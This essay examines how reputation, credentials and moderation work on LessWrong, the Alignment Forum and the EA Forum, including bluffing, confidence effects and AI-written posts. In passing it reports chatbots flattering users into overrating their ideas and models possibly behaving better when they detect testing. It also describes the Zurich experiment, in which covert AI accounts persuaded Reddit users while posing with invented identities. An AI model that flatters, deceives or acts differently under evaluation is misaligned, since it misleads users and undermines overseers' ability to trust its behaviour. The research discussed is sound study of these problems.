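# Reputation, credentials and moderation in online discussion of AI risk

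## The forums and the basic ideas

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are three linked websites where researchers, students and amateurs publish and debate much of the thinking about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Much of the discussion concerns alignment, the technical problem of getting such systems to act in accordance with human values. Unlike in a journal, authors post directly or after a short check, readers vote and comment, and a small staff decides what stays up and how prominently it appears. These arrangements matter more than they would on a forum where readers could quickly test the advice. Most people who read a claim about AI risk have no way to test it, so they judge it by the votes, the author's name and job, and how sure the author sounds.

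### Who runs the three sites, and who reads them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss human reasoning. Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that now runs the site, says that LessWrong had nearly died by 2016 and that Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit, began rebuilding it in 2017. Several million people visited in 2025, far more than ever write there. Programmers and AI researchers are heavily overrepresented among the regulars.

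The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for researchers. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from August 2021, lists about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by several hundred researchers, and 50 to 100 members who could post without review. Those members worked at AI companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, at university centres and at nonprofits, or collaborated with people who did. According to the FAQ, the two sites share a database, every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Each site keeps its own karma, the running total of votes that a post, comment or user has received from other users.

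The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. AI risk is one of its main subjects, along with global health and animal welfare. Ryan Carey set up the site, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took it over in 2017. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 initial announcement*, from 2018, described a plan to move the site to LessWrong's new code and carry over users' accounts and karma. The EA Forum then ran for some years on a synchronised copy of that code. A LessWrong developer, commenting under *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, says the two codebases were merged in 2021.

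The two sites have such similar voting and posting tools because of that shared history, but their code is now being developed separately. LessWrong converted its code to a new framework in 2025. In June 2026 CEA's *EA Forum Update* announced a separate rewrite, which began with the home page and the post page and should take another 12 to 18 months. One user reported under the announcement that the button for copying a post to LessWrong had stopped working. Features that were identical for years may now become different.

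A small team runs the EA Forum. CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) put the team at 2.5 full-time positions and roughly $600,000 a year, and a commenter there put the site's use at around 240 hours a day across all users. A year later, in the farewell post *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the forum's outgoing head estimated the team at a little over 1.5 full-time positions and named Toby Tremlett as the person now in charge of the forum and its moderators. Any mechanism that needs staff to read closely has to work with that number of staff.

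### Why arguments made there travel

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat the people around these sites as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They locate its culture in four places: web forums and career advising (counted as one), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading safety papers on the forums in the evenings. On this account, a post can have influence without directly persuading a minister, because its readers take its ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

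Paul Christiano's career is a real example of this route. Christiano wrote one of the four introductory series that the Alignment Forum recommends to newcomers, worked at OpenAI, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit from which the model-testing organisation METR grew. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a magazine article from late 2025, reports all of this except the reading list, and adds that Christiano had become head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups concerned with transformative AI. The same foundation is the magazine's main funder, which makes the article's critical tone somewhat more credible. These connections make it plausible that a confident error on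 one of these sites could end up in a grant or a government test, though they don't establish how often a post changes a decision.

Authors use the forums partly because publishing there is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. The AI researcher David Krueger asked people outside academia why they avoid the usual venues. Their more mundane answers included that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they do not know how to write such papers, and that nobody wants to write them.

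Work posted on a forum has no reviewer who is obliged to read it. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a LessWrong post by people founding a peer-reviewed alternative, calls the feedback on informally published work "extremely uneven and illegible", with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular pieces. The founders have a journal to promote, but their complaint is specific. Their earlier announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, proposes paying reviewers and attaching their names to their reviews, which suggests that they see the shortage of expert time as the underlying problem.

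### Moderation, reputation and credentials

Moderation is the set of decisions, by people or software, about who may post, which contributions appear and how prominently, and what happens to those who break the rules. When a post passes moderation, somebody has found its text acceptable. This is useful to know, but a moderator who can judge whether an argument is coherent usually cannot check whether the experiment it describes took place.

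The EA Forum's outgoing head used to believe, more or less, that readers could sort content without moderators. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, she writes that she no longer trusts the community to be good at correcting itself, and that drama drives the most engagement and produces the worst comment sections. This is one manager's impression, though she had run the team for about two years and could see the usage figures.

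Reputation is what a community infers about a person from their past conduct on the site. Readers can gather from it that other members valued the author's earlier writing and that the author now has something to lose, but they learn much less about why members valued that writing. A reputation earned by clear essays on ethics does not carry over to claims about neural networks, and a newcomer has no reputation, whatever they know. Members' opinions may also not be independent. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming" (AI systems covertly pursuing aims of their own) with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They worry that a small set of overlapping authors from a tight-knit community may over-interpret what they see. If they are right, fifty approving votes from that community may be much weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions.

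A credential is a claim about a person that someone else vouches for, such as a degree, a job or a membership. A computer science degree means that examiners once checked certain skills. A job at an AI company suggests competence and perhaps access to models that outsiders cannot examine. Neither shows that the person's current claim is right. A job also brings interests, which give readers reason to wonder what the author had to leave out. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

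### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists distinguish between costly signals and cheap talk, which helps in judging all of these signs. A costly signal is an action that is worthwhile for someone who has the quality in question but not for someone who lacks it. In the standard example, Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer can infer ability from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that able students find the degree easier to get. A statement is cheap talk if making it takes the same effort and carries the same risk for the speaker whether it is true or false. "I have worked on this for years" is cheap talk on an anonymous forum, and so is "I am 95% sure" when nobody will ever score the prediction.

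The condition can be written down. Let *B* be what a poster gains from being believed, *h* the cost of the signal to someone who did the work, and *b* its cost to someone who is bluffing, that is, presenting themselves as knowing more than they do, whether or not they are aware of it. The signal separates the two when

*h* < *B* < *b*.

Publishing one's code and raw results is an example. A person who ran the experiment may need only an afternoon to tidy the files, while a bluffer has to run the experiment after all or forge the files, which might take weeks. If being believed is worth a few days' effort, only the honest poster will publish. The inequality also shows how a signal can fail. Better forging tools lower *b*, and jobs and grants that depend on forum standing raise *B*, perhaps above *b*. If *h* rises above *B*, honest people stop sending the signal, starting with those who have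 the least time or money. Expense alone does little to separate honest people from bluffers. A $50 posting fee is the same for both, so it only screens out people who don't have $50 to spare.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker and listener have similar enough aims. Many people on these forums want to get the answer right, and a remark like "I only skimmed the paper" is easy to believe because the speaker gains nothing by it. But readers cannot tell which speakers share their aims.

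### Two ways for a filter to fail

Entry checks, votes and credential requirements all act as filters, which can err by letting a bad post in or keeping a good one out. Without more information about each post, making one error rarer makes the other more common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum receives 100 submissions, of which 10 are worth reading, and that its moderators correctly judge 90% of both the good and the bad submissions. They admit 9 good posts and 9 bad ones, so half of what readers see is bad, because bad submissions are so much more numerous. Now suppose the moderators become stricter and admit only 2% of the bad posts, but also only 60% of the good ones. Readers then see 6 good posts and about 2 bad ones, which feels like a great improvement, but they never see the other 4 good posts.

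Those four are unlikely to be a random sample. A strict filter tends to reject good posts that look like bad ones because the author is unknown, the vocabulary is unfamiliar, or the conclusion seems wrong to the person checking. Everybody can see a bad post that gets through and complain about it, but often only the author knows about a good post that was rejected. This difference probably makes moderators stricter over time, even when nobody intends it.

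A comment under the Alignment Forum's FAQ says that researchers should be able to trust that everything they read there will interest them, even if the site loses some good material as a result. The forum's link to LessWrong reduces this loss, since under the 2021 rules a submission that the Alignment Forum turned down still appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could read and discuss it. LessWrong has no such built-in alternative for authors it rejects.

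### Why AI risk is a hard case

Reputation, credentials and moderation would matter less if readers could check every claim themselves. They can check some. If someone reports that a public model gives dangerous answers to a certain prompt, others can try the prompt. But many of the important claims are about systems that don't exist yet, such as the claim that a training method that works on today's models will fail on much more capable ones. Evidence on that may take years to arrive, and by then few people will remember who made which claims.

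Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a further problem with claims of safety as one of "evidence-of-absence". Safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even under conditions that nobody tested, while ordinary AI research shows that a system can do something. A clean test result can be weak evidence of safety. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers face a similar problem and aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they have accident records and a good understanding of how parts fail. AI researchers mostly lack both, and a model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

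Published research also offers readers little outside checking. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers for any independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break the central claim, and found none. With such a small sample, the upper end of Navaie's 95% interval is 3.84/(10 + 3.84), or 27.8%, so as many as a quarter of all such papers might still have had outside checks. Navaie also did the coding alone and proposes a code of practice that would fill the gap, so the result is a first indication, though a striking one. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations, which is far easier for an author than getting an outside audit.

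Credentials cannot easily make up for this, because no degree certifies expertise in how future AI systems will fail. People come to the subject from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and elsewhere, and some come from no academic field. The field's history makes it awkward to insist on formal qualifications, since requiring a university post would have kept out much of the early work. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's writings, and Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

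The early writers on alignment are remembered because their subject turned out to matter. Their example doesn't show that outsiders are usually right, because it leaves out the other unknown authors who were wrong. Who counts as an outsider also depends on the community. Academic researchers in language processing complain, in the same article, that newcomers from the safety community rediscover methods that already exist. A professor who makes this complaint on LessWrong may have excellent credentials but no reputation on the site.

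### Four strangers

Each mechanism can be applied to the same made-up case. In it, most active members of a forum believe that a widely used AI model deliberately hides its mistakes during long tasks. In one week, four strangers each post a confident claim about a flaw in that model.

- The specialist has tested models of this kind for years. She ran the experiment she describes and found the hiding, but her employer will not let her publish the raw logs.
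- The outsider is a hospital statistician who has never worked in AI. He reanalysed public test results and argues that the supposed hiding comes from a scoring error, and that the real flaw is duller: the model loses track of its earlier steps. His post is dissent, a reasoned contribution that goes against what most active members of the forum believe.
- The bluffer has read the forum for months and tested nothing. He repeats the majority view in the forum's own vocabulary, hints at experience he does not have, and half believes himself.
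- The automated account posts text that a language model wrote and no person read. It reports precise figures from experiments that never took place.

All four accounts are new and have no karma, and all four posts are fluent and give a confidence of 95%. The specialist and the outsider disagree about the hiding, so at least one of them is wrong. But both did the work they describe, and other people could learn something by arguing with either of them.

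## How bluffing persuades readers, and what AI-written text adds

Two of the four strangers, the bluffer and the automated account, sound as good as the two who did the work. In experiments on how people judge claims they cannot test, people tend to give credit for difficulty and confidence, and they mainly stop when they can easily find out who was right.

### Obscurity that passes for depth

The LessWrong post *The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, by the pseudonymous SocratesDissatisfied, starts with a listener who can't follow what someone is saying. The speaker may know far more than the listener or may be talking nonsense. The listener can't easily tell which, because any reflective person knows that plenty of people are cleverer than they are, and that even more have specialist knowledge they lack. So the listener looks to social cues such as education, position, confidence and quick answers.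 Readers use sophisticated language and complicated arguments in the same way.

A speaker can produce most of these cues without having anything to say. SocratesDissatisfied uses the term "incomprehensibility bluffing" for being deliberately unintelligible in order to look intellectually superior, and adds that confidence and status may work better the less sense the speaker makes. This is probably because listeners who can't follow an argument have only the cues to judge it by.

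Bluffing is easy because nonsense takes less work to construct than sense. A bluff is also hard to refute. Suppose a post warns of "recursive value incoherence" in language models and never defines it. If a critic shows that a model's stated values stay the same across a thousand conversations, the author can reply that they meant a different kind of incoherence. Critics of an obscure claim mostly end up attacking things its author never quite said, so the author can easily answer them.

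Listeners also have reasons to keep quiet. Saying "I don't understand" sounds like admitting ignorance, so even someone who thinks the argument is probably nonsense may leave the question to somebody else. If everyone does this, each listener takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood. Politeness makes it worse, because telling someone that their theory makes no sense is more insulting than telling them it is wrong, which at least treats it as a theory. People who argue in good faith are especially reluctant to insult anyone. The effect may be stronger on a forum than in a room, since nobody can see the puzzled faces of readers who gave up halfway.

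A bluffer can also fool himself. If he doesn't understand his own theory, either he is talking nonsense or he is more insightful than he can grasp, and the second explanation is much more flattering. One commenter objected that "bluff" is an odd word for something a person does sincerely.

SocratesDissatisfied lists several signs of bluffing. Bluffers use special terms where ordinary words would do. They resist simplifying, although almost any theory can be explained through an analogy or an overview, and they make people who ask questions feel stupid. They lack independent signs of competence, such as a job at CERN, which makes it reasonable to trust a physicist whose arguments readers can't follow. They are also very sure of themselves in fields where few people have grounds to be. None of these signs is conclusive, since the specialist, for example, will look evasive when readers ask for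 logs she isn't allowed to share.

The proposed remedy is to ask for a clear explanation and, if none comes, to say openly that the theory does not make sense. Asking gives an honest speaker a chance to show that the theory has substance. If it has none, saying so lets other doubters know they are not alone, and some may then speak up too.

Several commenters thought the post too quick to suspect people, since a speaker and a listener may share too few facts and terms, or the speaker may be bad at explaining. Someone who regularly explains technical work to non-technical colleagues described how hard it is to translate on the spot, and estimated that bluffing is "a small minority of such cases". SocratesDissatisfied accepted that the original wording had implied only two possibilities, and changed it. Commenters also suggested tests gentler than an accusation. A reader can spend half an hour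 on the basics of a field and then ask about them, which one commenter said catches a large share of charlatans. The reader can also ask for something concrete, such as a simple example of the objects in a theorem, a prediction from a physical theory, or a dilemma that a moral position would settle.

Two commenters disagreed about whether jargon helps bluffers. One had thought jargon mostly good, but now worried that a community's willingness to use it creates a fog in which bluffing is easier. The other replied that jargon exposes bluffers, because laypeople who pose as experts often misuse terms. Both may be right, for different readers. Only readers who know a term can spot its misuse, and the bluffer among the four strangers mostly uses the terms correctly.

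Another comment explains that the more a reader knows, the more suspicious they should be of a text they can't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 posts are nonsense that nobody can follow. A newcomer also fails to follow half of the 90 sound posts, so nonsense makes up 10 of the 55 posts that baffle them, or 18%, and they are right to doubt themselves. An experienced reader fails to follow only a tenth of the sound posts, so nonsense makes up 10 of the 19 posts that baffle them, or 53%, which gives them good reason to ask what the author means.

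An experiment supports the idea that what fools people depends on their training. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) gave two abstracts of published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, to 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation, but it came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in either abstract. Plus Magazine reports that people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not fooled, but people from the humanities, social sciences and education rated the abstract with the equation higher.

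LessWrong's regulars are largely technical, so an irrelevant equation would probably impress fewer of them. Similarly, one commenter under *The Incomprehensibility Bluff* says programmers are used to incomprehensible code turning out to be wrong. But a programmer reading moral philosophy may be about as easy to bluff as Eriksson's sociologists were with algebra.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

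The bluffer among the four strangers writes clearly enough, but his advantage is his claim to be 95% sure. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested how people react to such claims. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning his stated confidence roughly matched how often he was right, and the other was overconfident. If both were right about 18 of 24 stocks, for instance, an adviser who was usually 75% sure would be well calibrated, while one who was usually 95% sure would be overconfident.

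The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the research, adds that both advisers were right about the same number of stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Students thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also affected how many stocks they believed he had got right. Price and Stone call this shortcut the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

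Later research suggests that the heuristic is weaker where people express doubt in numbers. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 experiments with 4,806 participants, on predictions about stocks, sports and the weather. According to *Confident advisers valued over certain ones*, an article in the legal magazine LSJ, people generally preferred confident advisers but did not dislike an adviser merely for giving uncertain advice. They thought less of advisers who said "I'm not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. This should help honest posters on forums where people routinely state probabilities.

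*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who do well on a test of reflective thinking tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless certainty is reasonable in the situation. Less reflective people take it as a sign of expertise. LessWrong began as a site about reasoning, so its readers are plausibly more reflective than average, and stating an unqualified 95% may help a bluffer less there.

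Unfortunately, Palmeira and Heath also found that an adviser can look more expert to such readers by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one prediction to the next. So a bluffer who would have written 95% throughout might instead write that he is 85% sure of the main claim, 60% sure of the mechanism and 30% sure that it applies to other models, without knowing any more about the subject.

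### When confidence backfires

Confidence makes speakers less credible once people catch them in an error. Tenney and colleagues (2007) showed this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. When the witness made no mistake, students believed a witness who was absolutely sure more than one who admitted doubt. In the other versions, the witness got the time of a thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half, and students found the confident witness less credible than the doubtful one.

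This experiment was small, with about a dozen readers per version, but a second one with 103 participants gave the same result. The participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about a separate matter, what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. People seem to judge claims they can't check by details they can. Forum readers could do the same, for example by looking up whether a cited paper exists.

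In a later paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people who know nothing else about a speaker assume that confidence is a sign of accuracy, and that they drop this assumption once they see how the speaker's confidence and accuracy compare. If so, how much confidence persuades people depends a good deal on how easily they can get that evidence.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then could revise their guesses after receiving advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence, which averaged either 95% or 30%, separately from his accuracy. In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of five photographs. They rated the confident adviser as more credible than the unconfident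 one when both were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when both were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

The second study, with 377 people, had three versions. Some participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy it. Each photograph could earn a participant up to two tickets in a prize lottery, and one check on the adviser cost one ticket. The researchers measured the adviser's influence as

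influence = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|,

so that 0 means the participant ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely. The averages were as follows.

| Feedback on accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, confident advisers had much more influence, and people followed inaccurate advisers about as much as accurate ones.

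The version with feedback for sale is probably the closest to a forum, where a reader can often check a claim but checking takes time. Only 44% of participants bought any checks, and those with a confident adviser were less likely to buy one (35%) than those with an unconfident adviser (53%). Participants who bought none moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards an unconfident one. Among those who bought at least one, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

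Free feedback lowered people's opinion of an adviser who was confident and wrong, but it did not make him less influential than one who was hesitant and wrong. The participants, over 90% of them students, learned the truth within minutes, whereas a reader of a forecast about advanced AI may wait years to learn it.

### What readers must be able to check

Bluffers lose credibility for their confidence only if the claim is definite enough to turn out wrong and readers have access to evidence that would show it. Readers also need to know how sure the author was, and to connect the error with that author when the next post appears. All of this has to take very little effort, since a price of just one ticket deterred most of Sah and colleagues' participants. Some forums and forecasting sites score past claims to make this easier. Many claims about future AI systems are not definite enough to check,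 because nobody has said what would make them wrong.

If readers punish only the errors they can see, they will be hardest on people who show their work. The outsider used public test results, so anyone with a few hours can look for mistakes in his reanalysis. The specialist's logs are secret, and the bluffer has no experiment to examine. If the outsider made a small mistake in one table, he may well lose more credibility for it than the bluffer loses for doing no experiment.

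Readers can partly correct for this by giving credit for openness. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, argues that being easy to argue with is a virtue separate from being correct. She applies a version of this idea in her "epistemic spot checks", where she picks claims from a nonfiction book and checks whether they are well supported before spending much time on the rest. A spot check can rule out obviously bad work, but it doesn't establish that the rest is right.

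### Text that costs less to write than to read

A long, fluent, well-organised post used to be evidence of effort. Someone who knew the subject might write one in a day, while someone who didn't might take a week and still get things wrong. In the condition *h* < *B* < *b*, the effort *b* required of a bluffer was often greater than *B*, what he stood to gain from being believed. Language models have reduced *b* to almost nothing, because they can write a 2,000-word post in about a minute. At 250 words a minute, a reader needs eight minutes to read it, and a hundred readers together spend more than thirteen hours.

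*LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal written for LessWrong, argues that pasting in a chatbot's answer without checking or improving it is unfair to those readers. They give a comment their time because they believe its author tried to make it worth reading, so a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read. They could have asked a chatbot themselves, so they gain nothing from such an answer.

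Economists have studied the lost signal in the market for freelance work. Employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Tailoring used to take effort, and they interpret it as a signal of the worker's ability. Tailoring also predicted whom employers hired.

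Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same platform introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to the tool sent more closely tailored letters and became more likely to hear back from employers. Letters improved most among workers who had previously written poorly, so the tool substituted for a skill employers had used to tell applicants apart.

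*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but in this study the improvement did not lead to more interviews, because it was mostly in standardised passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. The overall conclusion is still that cover letters have become less informative.

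An employer eventually sees whether a freelancer can do the job, but a forum reader may never find out whether a post about AI risk was right. However, good prose was always an unfair signal of good research. With a model's help, a specialist who writes English poorly can now publish something readable. Readers lose little if the model improved her account of an experiment, but much more if it invented the experiment.

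AI also makes several of the signs of bluffing described in *The Incomprehensibility Bluff* less reliable. A bluffer with a chatbot rarely misuses a technical term. If somebody asks for a simpler explanation, he can politely post three within a minute, each with an analogy and a worked example. Such requests used to be difficult mainly for people who had no explanation to give. It still helps to ask for things that a model can't safely make up, such as a prediction about a public system or a file of results that others can rerun.

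### Discoveries that chatbots encourage

Some people who post AI-written nonsense are sincere. Someone has an idea about consciousness, physics or AI alignment and discusses it with a chatbot for weeks. The chatbot calls the idea important and supplies terminology, equations and eventually a draft paper, which the person posts. In the worst cases, people have reported psychotic episodes after such long conversations. More often, the person just greatly overestimates the idea.

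The usual explanation is the way developers train these systems. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring from small clues what sort of person is writing and where the conversation is going. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. A user who writes like a researcher on the edge of a breakthrough may therefore get admiring replies. Asking the chatbot to be brutally honest does not reliably help, because it may start criticising every idea, which is no better for identifying the good ones.

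This is the self-deception that SocratesDissatisfied describes, with the addition of a chatbot that never expresses confusion. It defeats many of the usual checks because the person has nothing to hide. They may have spent months on the theory, which is good evidence that they are sincere but no evidence that the theory is true. Questions don't embarrass them, because they are glad to answer and the chatbot will help.

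Better tests don't rely on the chatbot. The person can explain the idea to other people in a few sentences of their own, say how they have tried to prove it wrong, or use it to predict something measurable. People do make real discoveries with AI, so readers would be wrong to dismiss everything a model helped produce. But someone who has read dozens of worthless papers in the same polished style is likely to stop at the first paragraph of the next AI-written draft, even if its idea is sound.

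### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the researchers' method and results.

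Their system discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the winning reply usually appeared after a delay of about 15 minutes.

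The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478, leaving out posts that users later deleted. Personalised comments earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8% and community-aligned ones 9.0%, against 2.7% for human comments. The researchers summarise this as three to six times the human rate. Personalising the comments made no clear difference, since the 95% intervals for the personalised and generic conditions (13% to 25% and 12% to 23%) overlap almost completely. Comments that imitated the community's successful ones did worse than the other AI comments, but the two approaches also used different models, so style may not be the reason.

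The accounts collected more than 10,000 karma. According to the researchers, no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, though some may have suspected it without saying so.

The comparison with humans has several weaknesses:

- It sets the best of 16 drafts against every human who replied directly to a post, including people who dashed off a single line. The researchers partly answer this by comparing their results with individual users. The personalised comments did better than about 98% of "experts", users with at least 30 earlier deltas.
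- The analysis leaves out 55% of the posts, and users deleted them for unknown reasons. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete, the success rates are too high.
- The abstract does not state that the human comments came from the same filtered set of posts.
- A delta records that a poster reconsidered something on a forum they joined for that purpose. It does not show that the argument was true or that the change lasted.

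The most serious weakness is that the published rates don't show how much of the accounts' success came from better arguments and how much from invented credentials. Some accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to a post by the forum's moderators quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The abstract mentions none of these identities. The accounts could claim whatever experience suited the argument, which an honest commenter can't do. For a forum, the difference between arguments and credentials may not matter much, because a bluffer can use both.

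The researchers admitted to the moderators that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics committee had approved the project. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

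The moderators, who had helped with other studies, objected that the researchers had not asked them first and had manipulated members instead of observing them. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. That design avoids the deception, but researchers cannot use it to learn whether a real poster would have changed their mind.

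Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader commented under the Retraction Watch article that nothing could persuade them if such accounts were common. A reader who reacts that way won't be fooled by invented trauma counsellors, but will also ignore real ones and have no reason to believe the specialist, who can offer only her word that she ran the experiment.

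## Entry review, rate limits and moderators' decisions

A moderator has to approve the specialist's post before any reader can decide whether to believe her. LessWrong's staff read every newcomer's first post and first comment before it appears publicly. They became stricter in 2023, when many people interested in AI were joining, and *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* warned users to expect heavier moderation, especially of new accounts.

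### A first post on LessWrong

The March 2025 version of the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* sets out what moderators look for. A newcomer should show some grasp of the site's ideas about reasoning, such as treating beliefs as probabilities. The post should state its main point early, respond to arguments already made on the site, and be written for LessWrong's readers rather than pasted in from a personal blog. Posts about AI must meet a particularly high standard. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, and newcomers may challenge common positions if they engage with the existing arguments.

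Moderators look over about 20 posts and comments from newish users every day, according to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023), so a post that takes long to assess is at a disadvantage whatever its merits. Fiction is an extreme case. In the comments under *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), one moderator explained that the first few paragraphs of a newcomer's story don't show whether it is good, and that moderators don't have time to read the rest. This moderator wanted newcomers to post something easier to evaluate before publishing fiction.

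When moderators reject a post, they tick one or more standard reasons on a form. The author receives a longer explanation of each reason, often with a personal note. The reasons include beginner-level or low-quality writing about AI, ignoring earlier discussion, missing the basics of rationality, an unclear introduction, muddled reasoning, a crosspost meant for a different audience, and gratuitous offensiveness.

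If the moderator approves the post, it goes live, and the team usually watches the author's next few submissions before giving what the guide calls "full approval". A moderator has therefore found an approved user's early contributions acceptable but has not checked who the person is. Approval can also lapse in practice, because the software flags users for another review if their karma turns negative or readers downvote several of their submissions in a row.

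Of the four strangers, the bluffer fits these standards best. After months of reading, he can link to the right posts, put his main point first and state his confidence as a number. The specialist should get in too if she writes clearly, but the moderator can't see the logs that would distinguish her from the bluffer. The outsider, a hospital statistician, is more likely to be rejected. He may not know that LessWrong users have argued about scoring errors before, and a moderator could reasonably reject his post for ignoring those arguments. The automated account also has to get past software that screens for AI-written text.

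Learning the site's vocabulary takes an honest outsider about as much effort as it takes a bluffer, so it does little to help moderators tell the two apart. It does help them distinguish both from people who haven't read the site at all, which may be most of what they need from it.

### Hiding a post instead of rejecting it

Moderators on the EA Forum also check each new user's first post or comment, but mainly to catch spam, and the forum tells newcomers that they don't need anyone's permission to publish. Moderators sometimes move posts they think are poor off the front page and leave them on the author's personal blog. They decide case by case whether to do this with careless AI-written posts.

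A post removed from the front page is still available at its link. The outsider who wrote it can send the link to a colleague, readers can vote on it, and someone searching for the topic a year later might find it. Readers therefore have a chance to notice if the moderator was wrong, though the chance may be small because few people look for posts that moderators have taken off the front page.

LessWrong's moderators had tried something similar and disliked it. They used to approve many weak posts, often with a downvote, and let users judge them. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, many people read posts they got nothing from, and the posts still turned up in search results and on the page that lists everything.

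### The public list of rejected posts

The alternative was to block weak posts privately, which the moderators didn't like either. They often disagreed, so they were wary of relying on their own judgment when nobody outside the team could catch their mistakes. In 2023 they began publishing rejected posts and comments on a separate page, usually with the reason for the rejection. Literal spam goes through a different process.

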